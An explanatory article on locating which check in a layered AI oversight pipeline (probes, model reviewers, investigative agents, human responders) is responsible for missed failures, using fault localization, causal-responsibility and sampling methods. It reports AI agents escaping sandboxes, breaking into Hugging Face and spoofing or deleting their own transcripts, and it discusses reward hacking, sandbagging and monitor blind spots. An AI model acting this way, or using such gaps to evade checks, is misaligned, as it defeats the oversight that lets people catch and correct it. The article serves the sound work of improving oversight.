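# Finding which check in a layered AI oversight pipeline is responsible for missed failures

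## Layered oversight and the idea of statistical fault localization

Layered oversight monitors an AI system with several separate checks, so that one check may catch what another misses. The checks range from small classifiers that can run on everything to people who read only the worst-looking cases. Statistical fault localization is a software debugging method that uses records of many runs to find the faulty part of a program. A part that was active mostly in failed runs is a suspect.

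When harmful behaviour gets past every check, someone has to work out which check to repair. The evidence is often a log of what each check flagged and what it let through. This log is much like the records programmers use to locate bugs with statistical fault localization, so it is natural to try the same method here.

An *item* is one thing that a check examines: a request, an output, an action, or the whole session of an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor). A check either *flags* or *passes* an item. A *known-bad item* is one that the pipeline should have stopped, and that people know about because they planted it or found it in a later review. A *miss* is a known-bad item that the pipeline as a whole let through.

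### Why use several imperfect checks

Engineers call layered protection "defence in depth", and the idea is much older than AI. Nuclear plants, for instance, need reliable normal operation, but they also have surveillance systems and emergency plans in case it fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) explains the idea with the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents. Each protection is a slice with holes, and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up.

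Dung and Mai use a simple calculation to show the appeal of layering safeguards. One safeguard that fails one time in a hundred leaves a risk of one in a hundred. Ten weaker safeguards, each failing one time in ten, leave a risk of one in ten billion, as long as they fail independently and harm requires all ten to fail. If the ten always fail together, the risk is one in ten, which is why shared blind spots matter. Dung and Mai apply this to methods of training and designing safe models and set monitoring aside, but the same calculation works for monitors.

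Adding layers improves detection when a single flag from any monitor is enough to stop an item. In many pipelines, however, each check receives only what the previous one flagged, so a single wrong pass lets the item through, and adding layers makes detection worse. Ten independent checks in such a pipeline, each wrongly passing one bad item in ten, would together miss about 65% of bad items. This design is still useful because the expensive checks don't have to run on every item.

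Defence in depth also changes what counts as a good check. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) at Google DeepMind, has argued that tools for reading a model's internals are worth having as one layer among others. In a passage quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), he requires only that the layer "has some signal and is de-correlated" from the rest, even if it misses many things. So a check can be useful while passing most of the bad items it examines. This complicates the search for the check to repair, because a high pass rate (the share of the known-bad items it examined that a check failed to flag) may be what the designers expected.

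### A real pipeline

OpenAI adopts the principle by name in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which describes "defense in depth across the model lifecycle": sandboxes that contain models during research, close monitoring when staff use them inside the company, and protections against misuse once outsiders have access. The monitoring layer itself consists of several layers, and it is a good running example.

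In March 2026, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents with a single model reviewer built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). The reviewer examined the agents' tool use and internal reasoning after their sessions ended and sent suspicious cases to people. By late October, the company had four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026), followed by human response. This system is meant to let responders step in before an incident escalates, so "stopping" an item here means getting it to them in time.

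Layer 0 consists of activation probes. A probe is a small classifier that looks for one particular pattern in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. One behaviour that probes can detect is reward hacking, where a model gets a good score by cheating at its task. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and built probes that detect it in real time and at scale. Probes use little enough compute to run as the first check, but they are narrow. Henry, who builds probes, says that his detect the presence of a concept but not the intent behind it.

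Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, a second AI model that reads the record of what the first one did. It can use context that a probe has no access to. For example, an agent deleting files might be cleaning up as instructed or destroying evidence, and the surrounding text usually shows which. But the reviewer depends on that text being accurate. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside evaluator METR later found that the agents had researched how to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts. Henry reports that METR found successful spoofing in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it small in scale, and could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. A probe does not rely on what the agent wrote down, which is much of the reason to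 run both.

Layer 2 is an investigative agent, which can examine a case over several steps, whereas a plain reviewer reads it only once. Layer 3, automated investigation, compares the case with other logs. People then decide what to do, but they are slow and there are never enough of them. Like the other checks, they can miss failures, as when a tired analyst closes a real case as a false alarm.

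Other companies' pipelines may include kinds of check missing from this list. Text classifiers, for example, sort requests or outputs into permitted and forbidden ones without looking at the model's internals. Human auditors may pull a random sample of traffic, flagged or not. OpenAI evaluates its monitoring system using audits of its internal traffic, recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming (attempts by testers to get past the safeguards). Known-bad items tend to come from exercises like these.

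Suppose an agent sabotages an experiment and nobody finds out for a month. The layer numbers suggest an escalation, with each layer handling what the previous one flagged. If so, the probes may have passed the session, so that no later layer received it. Or the probes may have flagged it and the reviewer thought it was harmless, or the case may have reached a person who dismissed it. Retraining the probes would fix only the first problem. The March system had two places to look, the reviewer and the people, but the October system has five, and the number of possible combinations has grown even faster.

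### How debuggers rank suspects

Programmers have long had this problem. They distinguish a *fault*, which is a mistake in the code, from a *failure*, which is visibly wrong behavior by the program. When they notice a failure, they have to find the fault that caused it. Most still do this by hand, adding print statements and stepping through the code. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization*, a survey by de Souza, Chaim and Kon (2016), cites an estimate that testing and debugging can take up to 75% of development costs, which is a strong incentive to automate some of the work.

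In the best-known form of statistical fault localization, the programmer runs the program on many tests. For each test, a tool records which parts of the program ran, and the programmer notes whether the result was right. The resulting table is called a *spectrum*.

Take a small program that totals up orders for an online shop. One component reads the basket, another applies discount codes, and a third works out shipping abroad. Four test orders give this table:

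| Test order | Basket | Discount | Foreign shipping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ran | ran | ran | wrong |
| 2 | ran | – | ran | wrong |
| 3 | ran | ran | – | right |
| 4 | ran | – | – | right |

Foreign shipping ran in both of the orders that came out wrong and in neither of those that came out right, so it is the most likely source of the fault. The basket component ran in all four orders, so knowing that it ran doesn't help locate the fault. Discount ran in one wrong order and one right one. A *suspiciousness score* summarizes this comparison as a number for each component, and the programmer reads the code of the highest-scoring component first. There are many formulas for the score, and they can rank components differently. All the common ones would put foreign shipping first here, but some would put the basket component second and others would tie it with discount.

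A high score is a reason to suspect a component, but it doesn't prove that the component is at fault. The table would look exactly the same if the shipping code were correct but the basket component passed it the wrong weight, an error that does damage only when an order goes abroad.

According to de Souza and colleagues, Collofello and Cousins developed the first technique for locating faults from the paths that tests take through a program. They compared the stretches of code that ran in a set of successful tests with those that ran in a single failing test, and tried ten formulas for ranking them. Agrawal and colleagues later took the code that affected the result in a failing run, removed whatever also affected the result in a successful run, and inspected the remainder, which was often still too large to be much help. In the early 2000s, Jones and colleagues introduced Tarantula, which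 scores each statement by how often it runs in failing and in successful tests, and colours the code on screen by score.

Statistical fault localization is appealing for AI oversight because it requires so little information. Model-based diagnosis, a rival approach, builds a logical model of the program from its source code and uses it to work out which statements could explain the failure. Nobody can write down such a model for a neural network, let alone for a human analyst. A spectrum requires only a record of what was active and what the outcome was, and testing produces most of that record anyway.

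There are reasons for caution even in software. Researchers have mostly tested these techniques on small programs with one fault each, whereas real programs contain an unknown number of faults that can interact. De Souza and colleagues report that companies rarely use the techniques, and there are few studies of programmers using them to debug real faults.

### From lines of code to checks

Carried over to oversight, the correspondence looks like this:

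| Software | Oversight pipeline |
|---|---|
| A test | A known-bad item |
| A component of the program | A check |
| A run with a wrong result | A miss |
| A run with a right result | A known-bad item that the pipeline stopped |

(One trap is the word "pass". Programmers say that a test passes when all is well. A check that passes a known-bad item has made a mistake.)

No published study appears to have applied spectrum-based fault localization to a working AI oversight pipeline. A company could have tried it privately, since companies disclose little about what their individual layers let through. For now, any estimate of how well the method would work has to rely on evidence from ordinary software and from systems of AI agents that work on tasks together, along with an argument that this evidence applies to oversight pipelines.

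The argument has one particular problem. A faulty line of code causes a failure by running and producing a wrong result, whereas a weak check contributes to a miss by failing to act on an item that was already bad.

Software can also fail because code is missing. De Souza and colleagues count this among the ordinary causes of faults, as when a programmer forgets to handle an unexpected condition. Missing code never runs, so it has no column in the table and can't be ranked. The Hugging Face break-in also involved a missing check. In a report that Henry quotes, OpenAI says that its present monitor of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. Because it wasn't, ranking the checks that did run could not have identified it.

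A weak check that did run is a stranger case, because it has a column and the difficulty is what to write in it. Suppose that three checks all examine every item and that one flag is enough to stop it. Four known-bad items go in:

| Known-bad item | Probe | Model reviewer | Person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | passed | passed | passed | missed |
| 2 | passed | passed | passed | missed |
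| 3 | flagged | passed | passed | stopped |
| 4 | flagged | passed | flagged | stopped |

In software, a component is "active" if it ran. Here every check ran on every item, so the three columns are identical and every check gets the same score. Counting a check as active only when it flags an item doesn't help either. No check flagged the misses, items 1 and 2, so no check was active in a miss and the ranking identifies no suspects.

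The remaining option is to count a pass as activity, which at least records what went wrong. All three checks passed both of the missed items, so only the stopped items can distinguish them. The reviewer passed both of those, the person passed one, and the probe passed neither. By the reasoning that singled out foreign shipping, the probe is now the most suspicious check, because it was "active" in every miss and on no stopped item. Yet the probe has the best record of the three, having caught two of the four items, while the reviewer caught none and ranks as the least suspicious.

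This result has some justification, because the pipeline missed an item exactly when the probe passed it, and in that sense the probe is responsible. An engineer with a repair budget probably means something else by "responsible", and has to settle on a meaning before any formula can help.

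## Deciding what "responsible" means for the way the checks are connected

The meaning of "responsible" that is useful to an engineer depends on how the checks are connected. There are three basic arrangements, and real pipelines often mix them. In an *any-flag pipeline*, every check examines every item, and one flag is enough to stop an item. In an *escalation chain*, each check after the first receives only the items that the previous check flagged. A *routed pipeline* sends different items to different checks, by type, by apparent risk or at random.

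### The same three checks, connected differently

Suppose that check A has a pass rate of 40%, B 20% and C 5%, and that 1,000 known-bad items come in. Suppose also that the checks err independently, so that A's passing an item tells you nothing about whether B will. (Shared blind spots would change these numbers.)

In an any-flag pipeline, A passes 400 of the items, B passes 80 of those 400, and C passes 4 of those 80, so the pipeline misses 4 items.

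In an escalation chain that runs from A to B to C, a pass drops the item for good:

| Check | Known-bad items that reach it | Items it drops | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| B | 600 | 120 | 20% |
| C | 480 | 24 | 5% |

That makes 544 misses, 136 times as many as before, from identical checks.

The number of items each check drops is a poor guide to how good the check is, because fewer items reach the later checks. If C went first and A last, C would drop 50 items, B 190 and A 304. The total would still be 544, but C's count would double even though C was no worse. Dividing each count by the number of known-bad items that reached that check removes this effect and recovers the three pass rates, shown in the last column. A company that has counted only its misses can't do this division.

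Routing adds another component, the routing rule, which neither flags nor passes items itself. Suppose the rule sends 900 of the items to A alone and 100 to C alone. A passes 360 and C passes 5, for 365 misses. If the rule had sent everything to C, and C had done equally well on the extra items, there would have been 50 misses. One could therefore attribute most of the misses to either A or the rule, but a table with columns only for A and C leaves the rule out. Pass rates are also harder to compare, because A and C examined different items. If the rule sends the hardest sessions to C, C may look worse than A even if it is the better check.

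Random sampling is a routing rule too. An auditor who examines 2% of all items, and passes 5% of the bad ones in that sample, stops 19 of every 1,000 known-bad items. Perfect judgement would raise that to only 20, while doubling the sample would raise it to 38.

### But-for causes

An event is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This is the everyday test of causation, and courts use it too.

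In the any-flag pipeline, every check is a but-for cause of every miss, because each of the 4 missed items got past A, B and C, and a flag from any of them would have stopped it. This means there are three ways to fix each miss, but the but-for test gives the engineer no reason to choose one check over another.

In the chain, exactly one check drops each missed item, but that check is not always the but-for cause of the miss. If A had flagged an item that it dropped, the item would have gone on to B and then C, and either of them might have dropped it. Of A's 400 drops, B and C would both have flagged 304 (80% of 400, then 95% of that), and the other 96 would have been missed anyway. Similarly, C would have flagged 114 of B's 120 drops. C is the but-for cause of all 24 of its own drops, because no check comes after it.

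So 442 of the 544 misses have a single but-for cause, and 102 have none, because at least two checks would have had to change their verdicts to catch them. We can't tell the two groups apart from the log, because B never examined the 400 items that A dropped. Someone would have to run B and C on those items after the fact, which takes little effort if they are classifiers and a lot if one of them is a person.

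In the routed example, A is a but-for cause of all 360 misses on its route. The rule is also a but-for cause of the roughly 342 that C would have caught.

### Sharing responsibility out

It seems wrong to say that nothing was responsible for the 102 chain misses with no but-for cause. *Responsibility and Blame*, a 2004 paper by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, deals with this kind of case by giving each cause a *degree of responsibility* of 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that cause becomes decisive.

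Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other voters would have to switch before one more switch could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

If A and B would both pass a chain item and C would flag it, correcting A alone doesn't prevent the miss, but correcting B first makes A decisive. The same holds for B, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If all three checks would pass the item, each gets 1/3. Summed over all 544 misses, these shares give A about 351, B about 156 and C about 36. Unlike the raw counts of dropped items, these totals don't depend on the order in which the checks run.

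Oddly, they assign B half the responsibility for items it never saw. An engineer deciding what to repair probably wants this, because if only A were fixed, B would miss those items instead, but someone recording what each check did on the day would not want it.

The measure adds nothing for misses in the any-flag pipeline, because each check was already decisive, so k is 0 and every check gets a 1. It is more useful for the items that the pipeline stopped. All three checks flagged 456 of those, so none was essential and each gets 1/3 of the credit. C alone caught 76 items, B alone caught 16, and A alone caught 6. Switching C off would therefore raise the number of misses from 4 to 80, while switching A off would raise it only to 10.

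### Where an improvement buys most

An engineer with money to spend cares more about future items than past ones. Reliability engineers have a forward-looking measure called *Birnbaum importance*, which the mathematician Zygmunt Birnbaum introduced in the 1960s. A check's Birnbaum importance is how much the pipeline's probability of a miss changes per unit change in that check's pass rate, with the other checks held fixed.

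If the three pass rates are *a*, *b* and *c*, the any-flag pipeline misses an item with probability *abc*, so the importance of C is *ab*, which is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The chain misses an item with probability 1 − (1−*a*)(1−*b*)(1−*c*), so the importance of C there is (1−*a*)(1−*b*), or 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The table gives all the values and the number of misses that would remain if the engineer halved one check's pass rate.

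| Check | Importance, any-flag | Misses after halving (from 4) | Importance, chain | Misses after halving (from 544) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (40%) | 0.01 | 2 | 0.76 | 392 |
| B (20%) | 0.02 | 2 | 0.57 | 487 |
| C (5%) | 0.08 | 2 | 0.48 | 532 |

The checks rank in opposite orders of importance in the two pipelines. In the chain, the weakest check, A, matters most. Lowering its pass rate by one percentage point prevents 7.6 misses per 1,000 items, compared with 4.8 for C. In the any-flag pipeline, the strongest check, C, matters most, and the same reduction prevents 0.8 misses per 1,000 items for C but only 0.1 for A.

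This also explains why the probe came out as the most suspicious check in the earlier four-item table despite having the best record. In the any-flag example, C passes 50 items and 4 of them become misses, which is 8%. A passes 400 items and the same 4 become misses, which is 1%. These rates equal the checks' Birnbaum importances. So ranking checks by how often their passes go with misses puts the strongest check first. The ranking is working as intended, but a reader who takes "most suspicious" to mean "worst" will misread it.

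"Find the weakest link" is therefore good advice about chains, but people sometimes apply it to layers in general. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes a way for companies to score their governance of AI agents at four levels, from the single agent up to the whole fleet. Its index gives most of the weight to the weakest level, and it advises companies to fund that level first, on the grounds that the levels are coupled and can't make up for one another. That may be right for governance, where a company with excellent deployment tools and no working human oversight is in trouble. But the checks in an any-flag pipeline are there to make up for one another, so following this advice would mean spending the money on A, where a one-point improvement does the least good.

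C isn't necessarily the best check to spend money on, because cutting the pass rate by one point is a much bigger step for C than for A. To get from 5% to 4%, C has to catch a fifth of the bad items it now passes, whereas A has to catch only one in forty of its own to get from 40% to 39%. If repairs tend to remove a fixed share of a check's errors, the halving column is the better guide. All three checks are equal in that column because the pass rates are multiplied together, so halving any one of them halves the misses. It then makes sense to spend the money on the check whose pass rate is cheapest to halve, which could easily be A if nobody has put much work into it yet.

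Some of the easiest improvements come from changing a check's threshold rather than repairing the check. Almost any check will pass fewer bad items if its operators lower the threshold for a flag, but it will also flag more harmless ones. Each extra false alarm stops something harmless in an any-flag pipeline, whereas in a chain, extra flags from A only give B more to read. A weak first check in a chain may therefore need only a lower threshold and a bigger budget for the next check.

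Neither column gives the answer for a mixed pipeline. Suppose that A and B both examine everything, and that a flag from either sends the item to C, a person who makes the final decision. The pipeline misses 126 items in 1,000. The importances are 0.19 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.92 for C, so lowering a pass rate by one percentage point helps most at C, the strongest check, because every item that gets stopped has to go through it. But halving the pass rate of A or B would leave 88 misses, while halving C's would leave 103. The engineer therefore has to know what kind of improvement is available before deciding where to spend.

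In a purely routed pipeline, where each item gets one check, a check's importance is the share of known-bad items it receives. In the example above, that is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for C. The sampling auditor's importance is at most 0.02, however good the auditor is.

### What each check was for

None of these measures accounts for what each check was meant to catch. Suppose that in one of the 4 any-flag misses, an agent copied a customer database. All three checks passed the session, so all three are but-for causes. But if A is a probe trained to detect reward hacking, nobody expected it to detect data theft. If B is a model reviewer instructed to look for data theft, B should have caught it, and most people would call B responsible.

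A standard example of this in philosophy is a plant that dies because nobody waters it. The gardener's failure to water it is a but-for cause of its death, and so is the King's, since the plant would have lived if either of them had watered it. We blame the gardener because watering the plant was the gardener's job.

To use this sense of "responsible", a company needs to list in advance which kinds of item it expects each check to flag. Otherwise, people will assign the duties after an incident, when it is obvious which check would have helped. The list should also include expected pass rates. If the designers accepted that A would pass 40% of the items in its area, neither a single pass nor 400 passes in 1,000 items is a sign of a fault. If A passes 550 in 1,000, something has gone wrong with it.

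Judging responsibility by duty can identify a different check than judging it by importance. For example, B may have failed at its job, while the next theft would be cheaper to prevent at C. I expect people reviewing the incident to care more about B and people setting the budget to care more about C. These priorities are consistent as long as both groups know which question they are answering.

### When the check never ran

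*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was already monitoring its models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write out as they work) on many of its large training runs and on most internal use of coding agents. It did not run those monitors on the evaluations where the incident arose. The accompanying technical report says that monitoring had concentrated on internal coding rather than research workloads.

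OpenAI had also left off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work, so that the evaluations would measure everything the models could do. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated independently. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) also report that the classifiers were intentionally off, and they think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Their investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, however, so the evidence for the gap in chain-of-thought monitoring comes from OpenAI alone.

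Some checks did run. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an evaluation on the same benchmark. OpenAI reports that the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Another alert on July 5 led to a larger investigation and some fixes, and the evaluations resumed on July 7.

A table of these events would have one column for the security tool and one for the people who responded to it. It would look like a short escalation chain in which the tool flagged the problem and the people let it go, so any reasonable ranking would put the people first. That finding would be fair but incomplete. OpenAI says that weaknesses in its response to early warnings contributed to the incident, but the chain-of-thought monitor, like missing code, has no column and so would not appear in the ranking.

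A better formula or more incidents wouldn't change that, as long as the monitor is absent from all the incidents. A ranking also always puts some check first, which makes that check look responsible even when every check in the table worked as its designers intended.

Adding an empty column for the monitor would not be enough on its own. Every entry for these evaluations would be "did not run", whether the item was stopped or missed, so the column could not correlate with misses. A table covering the whole company would be more useful. The monitor ran on coding agents but not on evaluations, so the table could show whether misses cluster where the monitor was off. Even if they do, evaluations differ from ordinary coding in many other ways that could explain the cluster.

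The but-for test can apply to a check that was absent, at least in principle. OpenAI's statement that its current monitor would have raised the alarm before the break-in is a but-for claim. OpenAI could make it because it had recordings of the agents' sessions and could run checks on them afterwards. It did the same with its auto-review system, in which a second model examines risky actions before the agent carries them out. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session it tested.

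Replays like these are the best available evidence of how well a missing check would have worked, but they probably overstate it somewhat. During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident, so the monitor it could have switched on in early July might have done less well.

The but-for test also counts too many missing checks as causes. The break-in might equally have failed if OpenAI had run any of a hundred other monitors, including ones that nobody has invented. The test can't single out one of them, just as it can't single out the gardener rather than the King when nobody waters a plant. That takes a judgement about which check ought to have been there. The judgement is fairly easy in this case, because OpenAI was already running the missing monitor on similar agents elsewhere in the company. OpenAI has since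 required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools. Anyone can now detect that a monitor is missing from such an evaluation by comparing the rule with a list of what ran, without computing any scores.

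## Finding the misses and labelling them correctly

In the examples so far, we followed 1,000 items already known to be bad, but a real company has millions of items and no list of the bad ones. It knows about the bad items its pipeline stopped, but its misses look just like harmless traffic in the log. Someone has to find some of those misses before anyone can rank the checks, and the method they use determines which weaknesses can show up.

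### Planting known-bad items

The surest way to get a known-bad item is to make one. A *seeded item* is a known-bad item that someone puts into the pipeline to see which checks flag it.

The idea comes from SAGE, an American air-defence system of the Cold War, whose operators watched radar screens for hours for aircraft that rarely appeared. The system added artificial aircraft, which kept the operators alert and showed how well each of them was doing. In *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, a book from the early 1970s, Gerald Weinberg proposed doing the same to programmers by secretly adding errors to their code. Harlan Mills of IBM then used planted errors to estimate how many real errors remain. If testers find 40 of 50 planted errors, they are finding about 80% of errors. If they have also found 24 real errors, there were probably about 30 to begin with, so about 6 are left.

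Seeding is especially useful for comparing checks because engineers can show the same seeded item to every check separately, even to the later checks in an escalation chain. If check A passes 80 of 200 seeded items, its estimated pass rate is 40%, plus or minus about 7 percentage points. Engineers can use the same 200 items to estimate pass rates for B and C.

Planted misbehaviour may not resemble the real thing. Weinberg admitted that nobody can imitate real bugs as well as SAGE could imitate real aircraft, and AI misbehaviour is probably closer to bugs in this respect. Tarre reports that OpenAI's latest monitor in March 2026 got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but that OpenAI noted the test was easier than real use in several ways.

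Some of the difference comes from how people make the items. A model is *sandbagging* when it hides what it can do. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that researchers typically produce examples by instructing a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its written reasoning. A model following instructions may behave differently from one that sandbags unprompted, and the editing may leave traces that a check can detect. Pass rates on seeded items are therefore probably too low. They also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought to plant.

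Seeding can distort measurements of human reviewers, because someone who knows that one case in twenty is planted will probably read more carefully. That was the purpose of the artificial aircraft. The company also has to record which items it planted. OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in its first five months, and many of them came from the company's own red-teaming. Counting them all as spontaneous misbehaviour would badly inflate the total.

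### Reading a random sample of what passed

A random audit can turn up kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought of, because nobody chooses which items to review. Suppose a probe is the first check in a chain and passes one million items in a month. The company sends a random 5% of them (50,000) on for review anyway, and the reviewers find 10 bad ones. Each sampled item represents 20 passed items, so the probe passed about 200 bad items.

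A count of 10 is small enough that chance can affect it a good deal. Random counts like this follow a Poisson distribution, so the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 4.8 to 18.4. Multiplying by 20 gives roughly 96 to 368 bad items.

To turn this into a pass rate, the company also needs the number of bad items the probe flagged. If people read everything it flagged and confirm 300 bad items, the pass rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%, with a range of 24% to 55%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish this probe from a check with a pass rate of 5%, but not from one with 30%.

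If the reviewers find no bad items, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the share *p* of passed items that are bad. The chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1−*p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A clean sample of 50,000 therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above 3 in 50,000, but there could still be up to 60 bad items in the million.

Audits take a lot of reading when misses are rare. In the example, reviewers have to read 5,000 items for each bad one they find. They can find more bad items with the same amount of reading if they read a larger share of the items that look suspicious. Suppose that 20,000 of the passed items scored just below the probe's threshold, and that these include 120 of the 200 bad ones. If the reviewers read 10,000 of these and 40,000 of the other 980,000, they should find about 63 bad items in the same 50,000 readings. To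 estimate the total, they multiply the roughly 60 bad items from the suspicious group by 2 and the roughly 3 from the rest by 24.5, then add the results, which gives about 194.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, work out a general rule of this kind for auditing AI agents. Reviewers should read the most items where the right label is least certain, but every item should have a fixed minimum chance of selection. Without that minimum, reviewers would never see the items that a check is most confidently wrong about.

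An audit can only find what the reviewer recognises as bad. If the next stage is a model reviewer that passes a fifth of bad items, the sample behind the 10 findings probably contained 12 or 13 bad items. Correcting for this requires knowing the reviewer's pass rate on bad items that the probe has already passed, which may be harder to recognise than average. A larger sample doesn't reveal items that both stages would pass, so it helps to have people read at least part of the sample.

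The sample can also only include what is in the log. At OpenAI in March, less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in custom or local setups. That could still be several thousand sessions in every ten million, and agents in unusual setups may behave differently.

### Reports from people

Users, employees and journalists sometimes report failures that the checks missed. These reports are valuable because they concern real items that got past the pipeline, whereas seeded items may not be realistic.

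Reports from people can be a large share of what a company learns about failures. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, studied incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors detected the rest. For other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. The share was higher for AI services partly because nearly half of them were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors had been adapted from ones built for other kinds of service. The AI incidents were mostly slowdowns and failed deployments, and only about 15% involved bad output from the model, which users often spotted first.

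Public records give a far higher figure for misses. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 incidents from a public database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5%. As they point out, an incident that a company catches and fixes quietly may never reach a public database. The 5% is therefore weak evidence of how often monitoring works. The Microsoft figure avoids most of this problem because it comes from internal records.

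Both percentages leave out the incidents that nobody noticed, so neither is a pass rate. The unnoticed incidents are unlikely to resemble the reported ones. For example, a user will notice if an agent deletes the wrong folder, but may not notice if it slightly biases an experiment.

Companies can also look for users who were upset but didn't file a report. OpenAI has AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood got worse, then consider whether something the model did might have caused it. This still misses users who didn't know anything was wrong.

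### Estimating how many bad items nobody found

The overlap between two incomplete lists of bad items can be used to estimate how many are on neither. Ecologists use this method, *capture–recapture*, to estimate how many fish there are. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Software engineers borrowed it to estimate the number of undiscovered bugs, first from the overlap between the bugs found by independent inspectors and later from users' reports.

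Suppose that a monitor flags 80 bad items, users report 30, and 24 items are on both lists:

| | Users reported it | Users did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flagged it | 24 | 56 |
| Monitor passed it | 6 | ? |

The monitor flagged 24 of the 30 reported items, which is 80%. If it flags 80% of all bad items, its 80 flags imply a total of 100. The two lists together contain 86 different items, so 14 bad items are on neither list. Multiplying the two numbers next to the question mark and dividing by the third gives the same answer: 56 × 6 / 24 = 14. With counts this small, sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from zero to nearly 30.

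The bigger problem is the assumption that being on one list makes an item no more or less likely to be on the other. Conspicuous misbehaviour tends to be on both. Here is a different population that produces exactly the same counts:

| Kind of item | Number | Monitor flags | Users report | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 75 | 60 | 30 | 24 |
| Subtle | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 175 | 80 | 30 | 24 |

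In this population, 89 bad items are on neither list, but the formula still estimates 14. The monitor's 80% catch rate is correct for conspicuous items, but it catches only 20% of subtle ones, and the users' reports contain no information about those. This *positive dependence* between the lists makes the estimate too low, and we can't detect it from the observed counts alone.

Dependence can also be negative. If a check blocks an action before it happens, users never see the result and can't report it, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. The method is better suited to a monitor that reads sessions after they end, as OpenAI's did in March.

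OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. The lower-left cell of the table is therefore zero. Because the formula multiplies by that cell, it gives zero undiscovered cases whether employees had reported three interactions or three hundred.

The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how many interactions employees reported, and Tarre's account doesn't include that number. If they had reported only 5, a monitor that passed 45% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of flagging all 5. At that pass rate, 80 flagged cases would mean the monitor had passed about 65 more. If employees had reported 30, the same reasoning would limit the pass rate to about 10% and the number of passed cases to about 8.

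Even 300 reports would not show whether the monitor catches subtle cases. Employees report what they can see, which is probably also what a monitor recognises most easily, so we would expect perfect overlap even from a monitor that catches every obvious case and nothing else. OpenAI did not present the result as evidence of zero misses. It said it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses things in open-ended real traffic, and that doing so would take more targeted tests and red-teaming.

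A related method estimates the chance that the next report will be of a kind not seen before. It divides the number of kinds reported exactly once by the total number of reports. If 30 reports fall into 12 kinds, and 6 of those kinds have come up only once, the estimate is 6/30, or 20%. An estimate this high suggests that the labels don't yet cover all the ways the pipeline fails.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend this figure to software developers deciding whether to release a program. They call it a conservative upper bound, but that is true only on average. In one of their simulations, with 25 reports and 20 equally common defects, it was below the true value in 47% of samples. It also drops to zero when every kind of defect reported so far has appeared at least twice. A kind of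 failure that nobody would ever report, such as quiet sabotage, adds nothing to the estimate.

### Working without any labels

*Latent class models* can estimate how accurate the checks are even when nobody knows which items are bad. They treat the true label as a hidden variable and find the error rates that best explain how the checks agree and disagree. Dawid and Skene developed a well-known version in 1979 for cases where several clinicians assess the same patients and nobody knows the right answers.

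The method needs at least three checks if all the items come from one population. Two checks can produce four combinations of flags and passes, but since the four shares must add up to 100%, they provide only three independent numbers. There are five unknowns: the share of items that are bad, and for each check, how often it flags bad items and how often it flags harmless ones. Three checks give seven numbers for seven unknowns. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests can be enough if they are used on two populations with different shares of positive cases and have the same error rates in both. That gives six numbers for six unknowns.

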